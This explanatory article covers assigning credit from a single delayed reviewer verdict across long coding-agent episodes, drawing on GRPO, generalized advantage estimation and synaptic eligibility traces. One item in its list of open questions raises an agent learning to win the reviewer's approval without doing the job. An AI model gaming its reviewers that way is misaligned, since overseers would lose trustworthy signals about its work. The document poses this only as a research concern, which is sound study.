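# Eligibility traces for assigning credit from delayed human verdicts on long agent episodes

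## The problem: one verdict, hundreds of earlier actions

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each earlier action contributed to a later outcome. It arises whenever a learner acts many times before finding out how well it has done. For example, a chess program may lose on move sixty because of a mistake on move twelve. An eligibility trace is one way to address this problem. It is a running record of recent activity, usually fading by a fixed factor at each step, that lets a learner use a later signal to learn from what it did earlier. Neuroscientists use traces to explain how animals learn from delayed rewards. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, use them to help software learn from delayed rewards too.

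This old problem now arises in training AI agents. An agent here is a language model run in a software loop that lets it execute commands and read the results. People who train agents often have a complete log of what the agent did but only a single verdict from a reviewer on whether the result was good.

### A rejected change

For example, a coding agent might be asked to speed up a slow page in a web application. It works for 200 turns, reading files, running the program, and repeatedly editing and testing the code. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or refuse. The next day a reviewer rejects it without comment. The fault was at turn 30, where the agent chose to store results in a cache that nothing ever clears, and the other 199 turns were competent work. The trainer has only the log and the verdict "rejected", and does not know which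 turn was at fault.

Real rejections often come late and without a reason. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents proposed in public repositories. Rejections took a median of 24.3 hours, compared with 1.2 hours for merges. Of the 480 rejections, 61% had no stated reason, and 37% came within a day and without any human text. Other kinds of work may draw more comment. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counts 4,274 rejections among 11,048 closed agent pull requests in well-known repositories, or 39%.

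Two hundred turns is long for an agent episode, but some training setups allow for it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts typical episodes at 10 to 30 turns for web browsing and at 20 to more than 100 for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Of the 859,176 recorded agent runs that *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes, more than half had ten turns or fewer. However, *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) reports training coding agents under a cap of 200 turns and 131,072 tokens, and Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, allowed up to 300 turns.

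### The vocabulary and one formula

An *episode* is one complete agent task, here the 200 turns from the request to the pull request. A *turn* is one action by the model and the environment's reply, such as a command and its output. A *token* is a word or part of a word that the model emits. A coding agent in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) averaged about 52 turns and 32,000 tokens per training episode, or about 600 tokens per turn. At that rate, the episode that produced the rejected change would contain about 120,000 tokens.

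The *policy* is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything in the episode so far. A *reward* is a number attached to an outcome. Here, an accepted change earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, with no reward before the end. The *return* from a given point is the total reward from there onward. Trainers can discount later rewards, but Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of current methods, that they commonly do not for language models. Without discounting, if the change is rejected, the return is 0 from turn 1, turn 30 and turn 199, so the return alone cannot be used to distinguish between those turns.

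The *value* of a point in the episode is the expected return from there if the agent keeps following its policy. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour at that point. If the agent had a 60% chance of acceptance before turn 30 and a 20% chance once it had chosen the cache, that choice had an advantage of −0.4. A *baseline* is a number the trainer subtracts from the return to measure outcomes relative to expectation. With a baseline of 0.6, an acceptance counts as +0.4 and a rejection as −0.6.

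One more term. The *score* of an action, which has nothing to do with a reviewer's marks, is the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. It is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make that action more likely next time. The basic policy-gradient update multiplies each score by a credit and adds up the results:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

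Here θ is the model's weights, α is the size of the learning step, and T is the number of actions in the episode. At step t, s_t is the model's full input, a_t is the action it took, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The gradient term is called the score. Â_t is the estimated advantage, which determines how much credit the action gets. A positive value makes the action more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. Yang and colleagues state the theorem behind the formula, which implies that if the estimates are right on average, the update moves on average toward a higher expected return.

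A trainer can compute everything in this formula except Â_t from the log and the model. Credit assignment means choosing the 200 values of Â_t.

The formula works for tokens as well as turns, so the credits could also be 120,000 numbers, one for each token. A turn's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its score is the sum of their scores. Giving a turn a credit of −0.4 is therefore the same as giving each of its tokens a credit of −0.4.

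### Two obvious answers

Psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed. *Rare Neural Correlations Implement Robotic Conditioning with Delayed Rewards and Disturbances* traces its older name, the *distal reward problem*, to the psychologist Clark Hull. In *Solving the Distal Reward Problem through Linkage of STDP and Dopamine Signaling*, Izhikevich (2007) points out that the firing patterns that led to the reward have ended by the time it arrives, and that every neuron and synapse has been active in the meantime. His solution is a three-factor rule, in which a synapse changes only when a broadcast signal such as dopamine follows activity on both of its sides.

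A stored log solves the first half of the puzzle, since the full record of turn 30 is still there the next morning. The second half remains, because 170 more turns followed the bad choice before the episode ended, and any of them might have caused the rejection.

One obvious answer is to blame every turn equally, giving each −0.6. In a single episode, this wrongly makes 199 competent turns less likely along with the bad one. But a choice that makes no difference to the verdict occurs in accepted and rejected changes alike, so its credit and blame cancel over many episodes. The cache appears more often in rejected changes, so some of its blame remains. For the plain update above, equal blame is therefore right on average, and it requires no theory about which turns matter.

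The averaging takes many episodes. Suppose a choice lowers the chance of acceptance from 55% to 45%, and the agent makes it about half the time. After n episodes, the measured gap between the two acceptance rates has a standard error of roughly 1/√n, so the true gap of 0.1 is twice the standard error only when n reaches about 400. Few projects have that many reviewed episodes in which the agent faced the same choice, and those episodes would be needed to learn about that choice alone.

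It is hard to say how much worse this gets as episodes get longer. Zhang points out that the noise in the update depends on the baseline, the mix of episodes and how the scores vary together, so no fixed multiplier can convert a figure for 20 turns into one for 200. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, goes further and claims that uniform credit systematically blames steps that did not cause the failure. "Systematically" seems too strong, because the errors, though large in any one episode, are not all in the same direction.

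The other obvious answer is to blame the latest actions most. Yang and colleagues call the assumption that actions close in time to a reward probably caused it temporal proximity. It is a decent guess for a rat pressing a lever. It also reduces noise, because only a few actions receive a large share of the credit. But if each turn in the coding episode receives 5% less blame than the turn after it, the choice at turn 30 gets about one six-thousandth of the blame that falls on turn 200, where the agent wrote its pull request description. If the agent had instead ruined good work by deleting a test at turn 195, the same rule would have worked very well. Whether to prefer recent actions therefore depends partly on where the decisive turns tend to fall in an episode, which is an empirical question.

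### What trainers do now

Most current training takes the first option. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all methods for language models work from the complete return, and the default is to do without a critic, meaning a learned estimate of the reward to expect from a given point in the episode. The best known of these methods is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The trainer has the model make several attempts at the same task and gives each attempt i a single reward r_i. The advantage is then

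$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Every token of attempt i receives this same number.

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each token in a failed one gets about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. The group average is a baseline that adjusts for the difficulty of the task, but it does not distinguish between turns in the same attempt.

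The original GRPO experiments sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question and capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, less than a hundredth of the length of the rejected change. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the announcement of a coding model, gives an example of the problem with longer episodes. An agent calls a tool that does not exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The one mistake hardly changes the final reward, which the announcement calls "a noisy signal for where it went wrong".

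Yang and colleagues give two reasons for GRPO's popularity. Trainers can usually restart a task and sample many attempts easily, and a critic is typically a second full-sized model that doubles the memory needed. The first reason no longer holds when a person supplies the verdict, because a trainer can reset the repository sixteen times but the maintainer reviewed only one change. Hou and colleagues also object that many real settings return feedback on only one attempt per task. They went back to using a critic and a single attempt, and their model solved 29.8% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, against 27.0% for an improved GRPO and 23.0% before training. Learning from single attempts can evidently work, at least on a benchmark that automatic tests can grade.

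### Three gaps inside one delay

The reviewer's verdict came late. That can mean three things, and a trainer who runs them together will correct for the wrong one.

Each action is some number of turns from the end of the episode. In a 200-turn episode, this distance is 170 turns for turn 30 and zero for turn 200. A rule that favours recent actions gives more credit to actions when this distance is smaller.

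In the example, the verdict arrives about a day after the episode ends. This wait adds the same delay to all 200 turns, and the agent does nothing more on the task during it. If the verdict had come in ten minutes, the log and the right division of blame would have been identical, so there is no reason to let credit fade by the hour. The comparison with animals is misleading here because a rat keeps sniffing and scratching while it waits, and each second adds more actions that could have caused the outcome.

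The model can keep training during that day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor updates a coding model from its users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, the model would go through four or five versions before the reviewer's verdict arrived. The verdict would then be used to correct a different policy from the one that chose the cache, and the new policy may already be less likely to make that choice. Trainers measure the change with the importance ratio, which is the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it.

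*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides this third gap further. It counts how many updates behind the trainer each token is and averages over the episode. That average is the sum of the lag that built up while the agent was working and the lag that built up after it finished. For example, versions 10, 11 and 12 of a model might each write a third of an episode, with version 12 current when it ends. If the trainer uses the verdict at version 17, the average lag is 1 update from the working period plus 5 from the wait, or 6 in all. In the paper's experiments, early progress slowed when older episodes were allowed into training, most of all at the largest limit tested, eight updates. Those experiments used mathematics problems with automatic rewards, and each update was a single training step, whereas a new version at Cursor comes from a whole cycle of data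 collection and testing. The numbers therefore don't apply to a next-day code review, but its lag can be divided the same way.

If the trainer pauses training until the verdict comes in, the wait is still a day, but the model receives no updates during it. Cursor avoids most of the problem because its feedback arrives quickly. Jackson and colleagues say that users usually react within an hour, so nearly all the data come from the version in training. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but "crisper", because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. The rejected pull request is an example of such feedback, though the verdict is only one word.

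### The questions, in order

Someone with this log and this verdict has to make several decisions in order, because each depends on the earlier ones.

1. Should credit go to tokens or to turns, and how fast should it fade with the number of steps to the end of the episode?
2. What number should a rejection become when the reviewer gave no reason for it?
3. If the model has changed since the episode, what correction does the verdict need? And how much can a trainer learn from a few dozen verdicts?
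4. Does the effect of one action on the verdict depend on another action, and what test would reveal it?
5. If it does, which other rule should divide the credit, and is it worth the cost?
6. How far back should credit travel when an agent might learn to win the reviewer's approval without doing the job?

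## How synapses bridge the delay before a reward

Animals learn from rewards that come seconds after the action that earned them. They have no log to look up, so their brains must keep a record of the action while they do other things. The leading explanation is that this record is held in the synapse, the contact through which one neuron influences another. Each synapse has a *weight*, which is how strongly a signal from the sending neuron pushes the receiving neuron toward firing. Learning changes these weights, so the distal reward problem is to determine which of the many weights a late reward should change.

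### Three factors, one after another

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In a three-factor rule, when a sending neuron spikes and the receiving neuron spikes a few milliseconds later, the pairing sets a flag at the synapse between them but doesn't change the synapse's weight. The flag fades over a second or so. If a reward comes in the meantime, neurons deep in the brain release dopamine over a wide area, reaching flagged and unflagged synapses alike. The dopamine changes the weight only at synapses that are still flagged.

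The flag is the eligibility trace. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018), a review of the theory and experiments, follows the idea back to the 1960s. It treats the flag as a candidate weight change that takes effect only if the third factor arrives. The first two factors are the activity of the two neurons, and in most modern versions both are needed to set a flag.

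Under *spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (STDP), the order of the spikes determines whether the synapse's flag is positive or negative. The flag is positive if the sender fires just before the receiver, since the sender may have helped cause the firing, and negative if it fires just after. Dopamine then strengthens synapses with a positive flag and weakens those with a negative one.

Izhikevich turned this into a model with three quantities. Each synapse has its own trace c and its own strength s, while the dopamine concentration d is the same for all of them:

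$$\dot{c} = -\frac{c}{\tau_c} + \mathrm{STDP}(\tau)\,\delta(t - t_{\mathrm{pre/post}})$$

$$\dot{d} = -\frac{d}{\tau_d} + \mathrm{DA}(t)$$

$$\dot{s} = c\,d$$

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. Each pairing makes c jump instantaneously, as the δ term specifies, by STDP(τ), where τ is the gap between the two spikes. Between pairings, c decays with a time constant τ_c of 1 second, so it loses about 63% of its size every second. DA(t) is the rate at which neurons release dopamine, which decays faster than c, with a time constant τ_d of 0.2 seconds. A reward adds 0.5 micromolar of dopamine to a background of 0.002 micromolar, so nearly all the learning happens in the fraction of a second after a reward.

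These equations are simple enough to solve for a single pairing. If the pairing raises the trace by c₀, and a reward raises dopamine by d₀ after a delay of D seconds, the strength changes by

$$\Delta s = c_0\, d_0\, \frac{\tau_c \tau_d}{\tau_c + \tau_d}\, e^{-D/\tau_c}$$

Only the last term depends on the delay. With Izhikevich's constants, a reward 1 second late has 37% of the effect of an immediate one, a reward 3 seconds late has 5%, and a reward 5 seconds late has 0.7%. Izhikevich chose to make the effect fade this quickly because earlier experiments in the hippocampus had found no effect when a drug that mimics dopamine arrived 15 to 25 seconds after the stimulation.

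### Forty rewards for one synapse

Izhikevich tested the model on a simulated network of 1,000 neurons with about 100,000 synapses. About 80,000 of these were excitatory, meaning they push the receiving neuron toward firing, and only their strengths could change. He picked one of these excitatory synapses at random and set its strength to zero. The neurons fired about once a second, so every few minutes the synapse's receiving neuron happened to fire within 10 milliseconds after its sending neuron. Each time, the whole network got a burst of dopamine after a random delay of 1 to 3 seconds.

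Izhikevich reports that in 42 of 50 runs, the chosen synapse reached the maximum strength of 4 millivolts within a simulated hour, after 40 ± 8 rewards. Rewards became three times as frequent on average, because a stronger synapse makes the rewarded pairing more likely. The other 79,999 excitatory synapses received the same dopamine at the same times. They changed too, but none reached 4 millivolts, and the overall distribution of strengths changed little, with most synapses staying below 0.1 millivolts.

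The trace survives the wait, even though both neurons keep firing, because STDP responds only to spikes that fall close together. Two neurons that each fire at random once a second will fire within 50 milliseconds of each other about once every 20 seconds, so a wait of 1 to 3 seconds will usually pass without a second pairing. Izhikevich's model works as long as close pairings are rare, while earlier models needed the network to stay quiet until the reward came. He expects his model to fail where neurons carry information in their firing rate, because rapid firing constantly produces close pairings in no particular order.

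In a harder test than one synapse and one pairing, he stimulated a group of 50 neurons every 10 seconds and counted the spikes that followed in two other groups, A and B, which represented two movements. When A fired more, he rewarded the network within a second. A and B responses were equally common at first, but A's share rose to nearly 80% in fewer than 100 trials. After trial 400 he rewarded B instead, and the network switched to B in fewer than 50 more trials. All 20 repetitions of the experiment succeeded.

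The rewards for A also strengthened the connections to B, though by less. If a neuron in group B began to respond to the stimulus but group A still fired more, the reward came anyway and strengthened the connections to the B neuron too. Similarly, when a reviewer accepts a pull request despite a pointless detour at turn 80, the acceptance can also reward the detour.

### Why unrelated activity takes many rewards to cancel

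Just before any given reward, many pairs of neurons will have fired close together by chance. Their synapses are flagged too, so the dopamine also changes them. After a single reward, the responsible synapse therefore can't be distinguished from the others.

Repeated rewards separate the responsible synapse from the bystanders. Suppose that each reward strengthens the responsible synapse by one unit and randomly strengthens or weakens each bystander by one unit. After 100 rewards, the responsible synapse is 100 units stronger, while a typical bystander has changed by about 10, because the net effect of random changes grows only as the square root of their number. Izhikevich also made the weakening side of the STDP rule 50% larger than the strengthening side, so chance pairings slightly weaken synapses on average.

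Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, write the average change in a weight as

$$\langle \dot{w} \rangle = \mathrm{Cov}(R, H) + \langle R \rangle \langle H \rangle$$

where R is the reward, H is the running record of pairings at that synapse, and angle brackets mean an average. The covariance measures whether the pairing and the reward tend to occur together. In Izhikevich's experiment it is zero for every synapse except the chosen one. The remaining term is slightly negative for all of them, because rewards are never negative and the average pairing is. Everything sinks except the one synapse that earns the rewards.

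This arrangement is fast because the rewarded event precedes every reward. Most learning problems are harder because an action may raise the chance of success only a little, and it will also occur in failures. Rules for such cases usually subtract the expected reward first, which removes the second term, so learning depends only on the covariance. According to Frémaux and Gerstner, these rules typically need thousands of trials to reach a good solution. The agent whose choice moves its acceptance rate from 55% to 45% faces the same difficulty, so the forty rewards are a poor guide to how many verdicts a trainer needs.

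A learner that subtracts the expected reward has to estimate it separately for each task. A running average of past rewards works well if the learner repeats one task. If it learns two tasks with different typical rewards, a shared average will be too low for the easier task and too high for the harder one, and Frémaux and Gerstner report that learning then fails on both.

### How long the flag lasts

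Theorists estimated how long an eligibility trace should last before anyone had measured one. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who reaches for a bottle three times, about a second apart, and grasps it on the third try. A trace that lasted much less than a second would be gone before the milk arrived. With a time constant of 1 second, the first failed reach gets about 14% of the credit given to the successful one. With a time constant of 10 seconds, it gets 82%, and the baby learns the failed reaches almost as well as the successful one. On this reasoning, a trace for learning simple actions should last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds.

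Izhikevich wrote that there was no direct experimental evidence for or against his model. The experiments came later. Researchers stimulated a synapse, waited, and then supplied the third factor, usually in slices of rodent brain. Gerstner and colleagues compare the results, with the delay counted from the end of the pairing:

| Region | Spikes paired | Third factor and its effect | Longest delay that worked | Delay with no effect |
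|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum | Sender first | Dopamine strengthens | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Visual and prefrontal cortex | Sender first | Noradrenaline strengthens | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Visual and prefrontal cortex | Receiver first | Serotonin weakens | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Hippocampus | Receiver first | Dopamine turns weakening into strengthening | about 1 minute | 10 minutes |

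The striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, gives the closest match to the theory. Yagishita and colleagues paired spikes ten times over one second, triggered a 0.3-second burst of dopamine at different times, and measured whether the synapse had grown after 15 such trials. It grew most when the dopamine came during the pairing. Dopamine that came 1 second before the pairing began had no effect. The window usually quoted for this experiment, roughly 0.3 to 2 seconds, is longer than the 1 second in the table because it counts from the start of the pairing rather than the end.

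The cortical results fit Izhikevich's model less well. Strengthening and weakening had separate traces that lasted for different times, whereas the model has a single trace that can be positive or negative. Dopamine helped to strengthen synapses in frontal cortex but had no effect in visual cortex. The one-minute figure for the hippocampus comes from an experiment in which the pairing lasted eight minutes and the dopamine about ten, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a brief reward signal. Gerstner and colleagues suspect that the result concerns memory consolidation, in which a similar flag, the synaptic tag, lasts about an hour.

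In another hippocampal experiment, Bittner and colleagues stimulated the inputs to a neuron for one second, too weakly to make it fire. If the neuron then produced a *plateau potential*, a long surge of voltage, within the next second or two, the stimulated synapses grew much stronger. They also strengthened when the surge came first. Five repetitions were enough for a change of around 200%. Researchers call this behavioural-time-scale plasticity. Bittner and colleagues think input to the synapse sets the flag whatever the receiving neuron is doing. Gerstner and colleagues disagree, because the stimulation raised the receiving neuron's voltage by about 10 millivolts, which they count as the second factor. They propose stimulating a single synapse so that the voltage hardly changes. If a plateau potential a second later still strengthens the synapse, setting the flag doesn't require a substantial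 voltage change. Under either interpretation, a trace can form without two spikes, and sometimes without dozens of repetitions.

None of these windows, except perhaps the tag's, would cover an ordinary wait for a reward in daily life. One solution is for the dopamine to come earlier. In another of Izhikevich's simulations, a neutral cue came about a second before a stimulus that reliably released dopamine. Within a few trials, the cue began to release dopamine too. When he added another cue one second before the first, the dopamine response moved to that one. The simulation captures only part of what dopamine neurons do, since it shows no dip when an expected reward fails to come. A learner with such cues needs a trace that lasts only until the next predictor of reward, rather than for the whole delay. A critic plays a similar role in reinforcement learning.

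### What people do with a late reward

If eligibility traces alone explained how people learn from delayed rewards, people should learn from any reward that arrives within a few actions of its cause. Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, gave 40 students and researchers up to 501 choices between pairs of shapes, without explaining the rules. In one pair, shape A earned a point at once and B earned nothing. In another, C earned a delayed point and D earned nothing. The delayed point came one to five trials after the choice of C, three on average, and appeared after a choice between E and F, whichever the person picked.

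Nearly everyone learned to pick A, but across the group, people picked C only 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Nine participants met the criterion for learning C, which was choosing it at least eight times out of ten in two consecutive blocks. Eight met the same criterion for D, which never earned anything, so Hirata and colleagues warn that the successes may be partly luck. Only one person described the task correctly afterwards.

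The choice between E and F had no effect, but 26 of the 40 people developed a significant preference. For 22 of those 26, the preferred shape had not been followed by significantly more points than the other. Hirata and colleagues suggest that people saw points appear right after these choices and became superstitious about them. This error comes from temporal proximity, and the same error is likely when a reviewer's verdict is credited to the agent's last few turns.

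Memory does not seem to have been the obstacle. In a follow-up, Hirata and colleagues told ten new people how the task was built, without saying which shape was which. All ten reached the criterion, after a median of 105 trials. Simple learning programs with a trace also solved the task if the trace halved at each trial, but not if it kept only 1% per trial. After three trials, the first trace retains an eighth of the credit and the second a millionth. The simulations show that learning with a trace could solve the task, but Hirata and colleagues did not fit them to individual participants, and they concede that a standard model cannot explain the people who settled on D.

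Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier (2026), in *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards*, did fit models to human data. Their 142 participants chose between symbols, half of which paid out immediately and half two trials later. Unlike Hirata's participants, they knew this from the start. The screen showed the immediate and delayed rewards separately in one session and only their sum in the other, where a 5 might be a 1 from the present choice plus a 4 from two choices earlier.

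The study compared two strategies as explanations for the choices. An eligibility trace credits every recent choice, with less credit for older ones. The other strategy, which Maulhardt and colleagues call tabular, credits the present choice and the one two trials back, but skips the one in between because it cannot have mattered. A hybrid model combined the two.

The hybrid had the best average fit in every condition, but in three of the four combinations of session type and order, its fit was not significantly different from that of a plain trace. The exception was the group that saw separate rewards in their first session, where the hybrid scored 343, the tabular model 358 and the trace 360 (lower is better). That group also made the best choices, picking the better symbol 71% of the time, against 61% for those who began with sums. In general, people relied more on the tabular strategy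 when the screen showed the rewards separately.

Maulhardt and colleagues compared group averages and did not sort people by whether they used a trace. Neither experiment therefore estimates how many people learn by a trace. Even the best models explained less than a third of the variation in choices. Participants in Hirata's experiment described looking for rules, such as a lucky position on the screen, and both research groups mention working memory and habit as further influences. Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) also found that people consistently gave too much weight to immediate feedback, and did so more strongly over time.

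Still, the contrast between summed and separate rewards helps in interpreting a reviewer's verdict. A one-word rejection is like the sum, and crediting recent actions by their distance from the verdict is reasonable when no other information is available. A comment that the cache never clears is like the separate display because it points to turn 30. A learner that still spread the blame over all the recent turns would be ignoring that information.

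### From a fading synapse to a stored log

The synaptic solution depends on four conditions, and the rejected pull request meets them unevenly.

- The reward has to arrive before the trace has gone. Sosis and Rubin (2025), in *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles*, note that a delay much longer than the trace leaves almost no change in the weights. Their own model gets around this by keeping the neurons for the chosen action active until the dopamine comes.
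- The same pairing has to precede reward many times. Forty was enough in Izhikevich's easiest case, and an agent may never face the same choice forty times with a reviewer watching.
- The reward has to work as a single number sent to every synapse, with no indication of which of them earned it. The verdict "rejected" is just such a number.
- Each synapse has to store its own trace and combine it with the shared number without reference to any other synapse.

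The last of these amounts to a *locality assumption*, that an action's credit depends only on its own record, its distance from the signal and one shared number. This is close to a physical necessity for a synapse, but it is a simplification for an agent's turns. It fails if, for example, the cache would have been harmless if the agent had added a line to clear it at turn 90, because the harm then depends on more than one turn.

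The main difference is that a synaptic trace fades with clock time and a log does not. During a day's wait for a verdict, even a tag with a one-hour time constant would shrink by a factor of about 26 billion. Waits inside an episode cause the same problem. If the agent starts a test suite at turn 60 and waits 40 minutes for the result, a trace that ran on clock time would lose credit for the turns up to that point, although the agent did nothing during the wait that could have affected the verdict.

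A synapse's eligibility trace fades partly because molecules can't hold a state forever. The fading also reflects a guess about causes, called temporal proximity, that recent events are more likely to have led to the reward. A log of an agent's episode removes the storage limit, but decaying credit over the log still relies on that guess. Frémaux and Gerstner similarly describe the decaying trace in reinforcement learning as a way to set a time horizon on the heuristic that recent choices deserve more credit.

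A trace also loses detail that a log keeps. Each synapse combines all its recent pairings into one number, and no later signal can separate them. The log keeps each of the 200 turns separately, so the trainer can wait for the verdict before deciding how to divide the credit, use a comment if there is one, and try a different decay on the same episode if the first works badly.

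## Computing a trace over an episode and setting its decay

A policy can have an eligibility trace too. Instead of pairings of spikes, it records recent scores, the gradients that would make each action more likely. At every step, the trainer shrinks the old trace and adds the newest score:

$$z_t = \gamma\lambda\, z_{t-1} + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad z_0 = 0$$

Here z_t is the trace after step t, γ is the discount on later reward, and λ is the trace parameter. Their product γλ is the *decay factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the trace survives each step. When a learning signal δ_t arrives, the trainer multiplies it by the trace and moves the weights by the result:

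$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \delta_t\, z_t$$

The trace holds one number for each weight in the model, just as each synapse has its own flag. The signal is a single number shared by all the weights. GPOMDP, an algorithm from *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), works this way, with the reward as the signal and β as the decay factor.

In the simplest case, the signal is the verdict minus a baseline, and it arrives once, at the last step. A trainer with a critic can instead use the *TD error* (TD stands for temporal difference):

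$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

V(s_t) is the critic's estimate, just before step t, of the reward still to come, and it is set to zero once the episode ends. Without discounting, the TD error for a step is the change in the critic's estimate over that step plus any reward received.

### The same update from two directions

The recursion works backward, since each signal gives credit to everything that came before it. A trainer can also work forward, by taking each action in turn and adding up the TD errors that follow it, with less weight on the more distant ones:

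$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

This is *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and tested on simulated robots. Both directions give the same total update. Writing g_t for the score of action t,

$$\sum_t \hat{A}_t\, g_t = \sum_t \sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t} \delta_k\, g_t = \sum_k \delta_k \sum_{t \le k} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t} g_t = \sum_k \delta_k\, z_k$$

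Both double sums include each pair of an action and a TD error from the same or a later step exactly once. The first sum groups the pairs by action, and the second by TD error.

For example, suppose an episode has three turns, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5. The critic's estimate is 0.6 at the start, 0.7 after turn 1 and 0.3 after turn 2, and then the reviewer rejects the work. The TD errors are +0.1, −0.4 and −0.3. In the forward calculation, turn 1 gets 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.3 = −0.175. In the backward calculation, the score of turn 1 is in the trace at full strength for the first error, half strength for the second and a quarter for the third, so it collects +0.1, −0.2 and −0.075, which also sum to −0.175.

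*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) proves this equality for language models. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (Mou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a policy that has changed since the episode. The trainer then multiplies each score by its importance ratio before adding it to the trace. This version leaves out clipping, which many training methods use to limit the effect of that ratio. The equality also requires computing every score with the same weights. If the trainer updated the model after each turn, the older scores in the trace would come from slightly different weights.

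Critics can learn from traces too. In the older method *TD(λ)*, the trace marks recently visited states, and each TD error adjusts the value estimates for all of them. *RUDDER*, a paper on delayed rewards (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), describes two versions, one in which a repeat visit adds to a state's trace and one in which it resets the trace to 1. The two are equivalent for a language-model agent, because its state is the whole episode so far and never recurs.

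Schulman and colleagues also derive GAE as an average of advantage estimates that look different numbers of steps ahead. Each estimate uses the rewards from the next k steps and the critic's estimate of what follows, so a larger k relies more on what actually happened and less on the critic. GAE averages over every k with weights proportional to λ^(k−1), which means a larger λ gives more weight to longer look-aheads. In a long episode with λ = 0.95, the average look-ahead is about 20 steps.

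The two extreme settings are useful reference points. If γλ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel when the trainer adds up the TD errors, which leaves

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where R is the verdict. This is the plain policy-gradient update with the critic as its baseline. With a constant baseline instead, every turn gets the same credit. If λ = 0, each action gets only the TD error of its own step. A bad choice that leaves the critic's estimate unchanged then gets no blame at all, whatever the verdict, so all long-range credit depends on the critic.

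### Fading without a critic

Without a critic, the only signal comes at the end, and an action n steps before the last one gets a weight of (γλ)^n. It is easier to judge a decay factor by its half-life, the number of steps over which the weight halves:

$$h = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(\gamma\lambda)} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

In the rejected change, the agent chose the cache at turn 30, which is 170 turns before the end.

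| Decay factor per turn | Half-life in turns | Weight at 100 turns | Weight at 170 turns (the cache) | Weight at 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| 0.98 | 34 | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% | 18% | 13% |
| 0.9965 | 198 | 70% | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A half-life of 200 turns needs a decay factor of about 0.9965. The usual default for λ is 0.95. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces that default to work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate throughout the episode. With a single verdict at the end of 200 turns, 0.95 would put 64% of the total weight on the last 20 turns.

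Fading can help because the turns share weights, so noise from 199 competent turns interferes with what the model learns about the bad one. Giving distant turns less credit removes some of that noise, but also whatever the model could have learned from those turns, so fading may not help overall. If a separate set of weights controlled each of the agent's choices, there would be no such interference to reduce. Multiplying the credit for turn 30 by 0.0002 would then shrink the useful signal and the noise equally, and the model would learn the same thing thousands of times more slowly.

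*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) shows that, for continuing tasks without a critic, the estimated gradient is close to the true one if 1/(1−β) is larger than the environment's *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps until its starting state no longer matters. However, the estimate's variance grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−β). The mixing time may be short for a robot that stumbles and regains its balance, but it can be much longer for a code repository, because a bad design stays in the code until someone removes it. The cache was still there at turn 200, so by loose analogy 1/(1−γλ) would have to exceed 170, which means a decay factor above 0.994.

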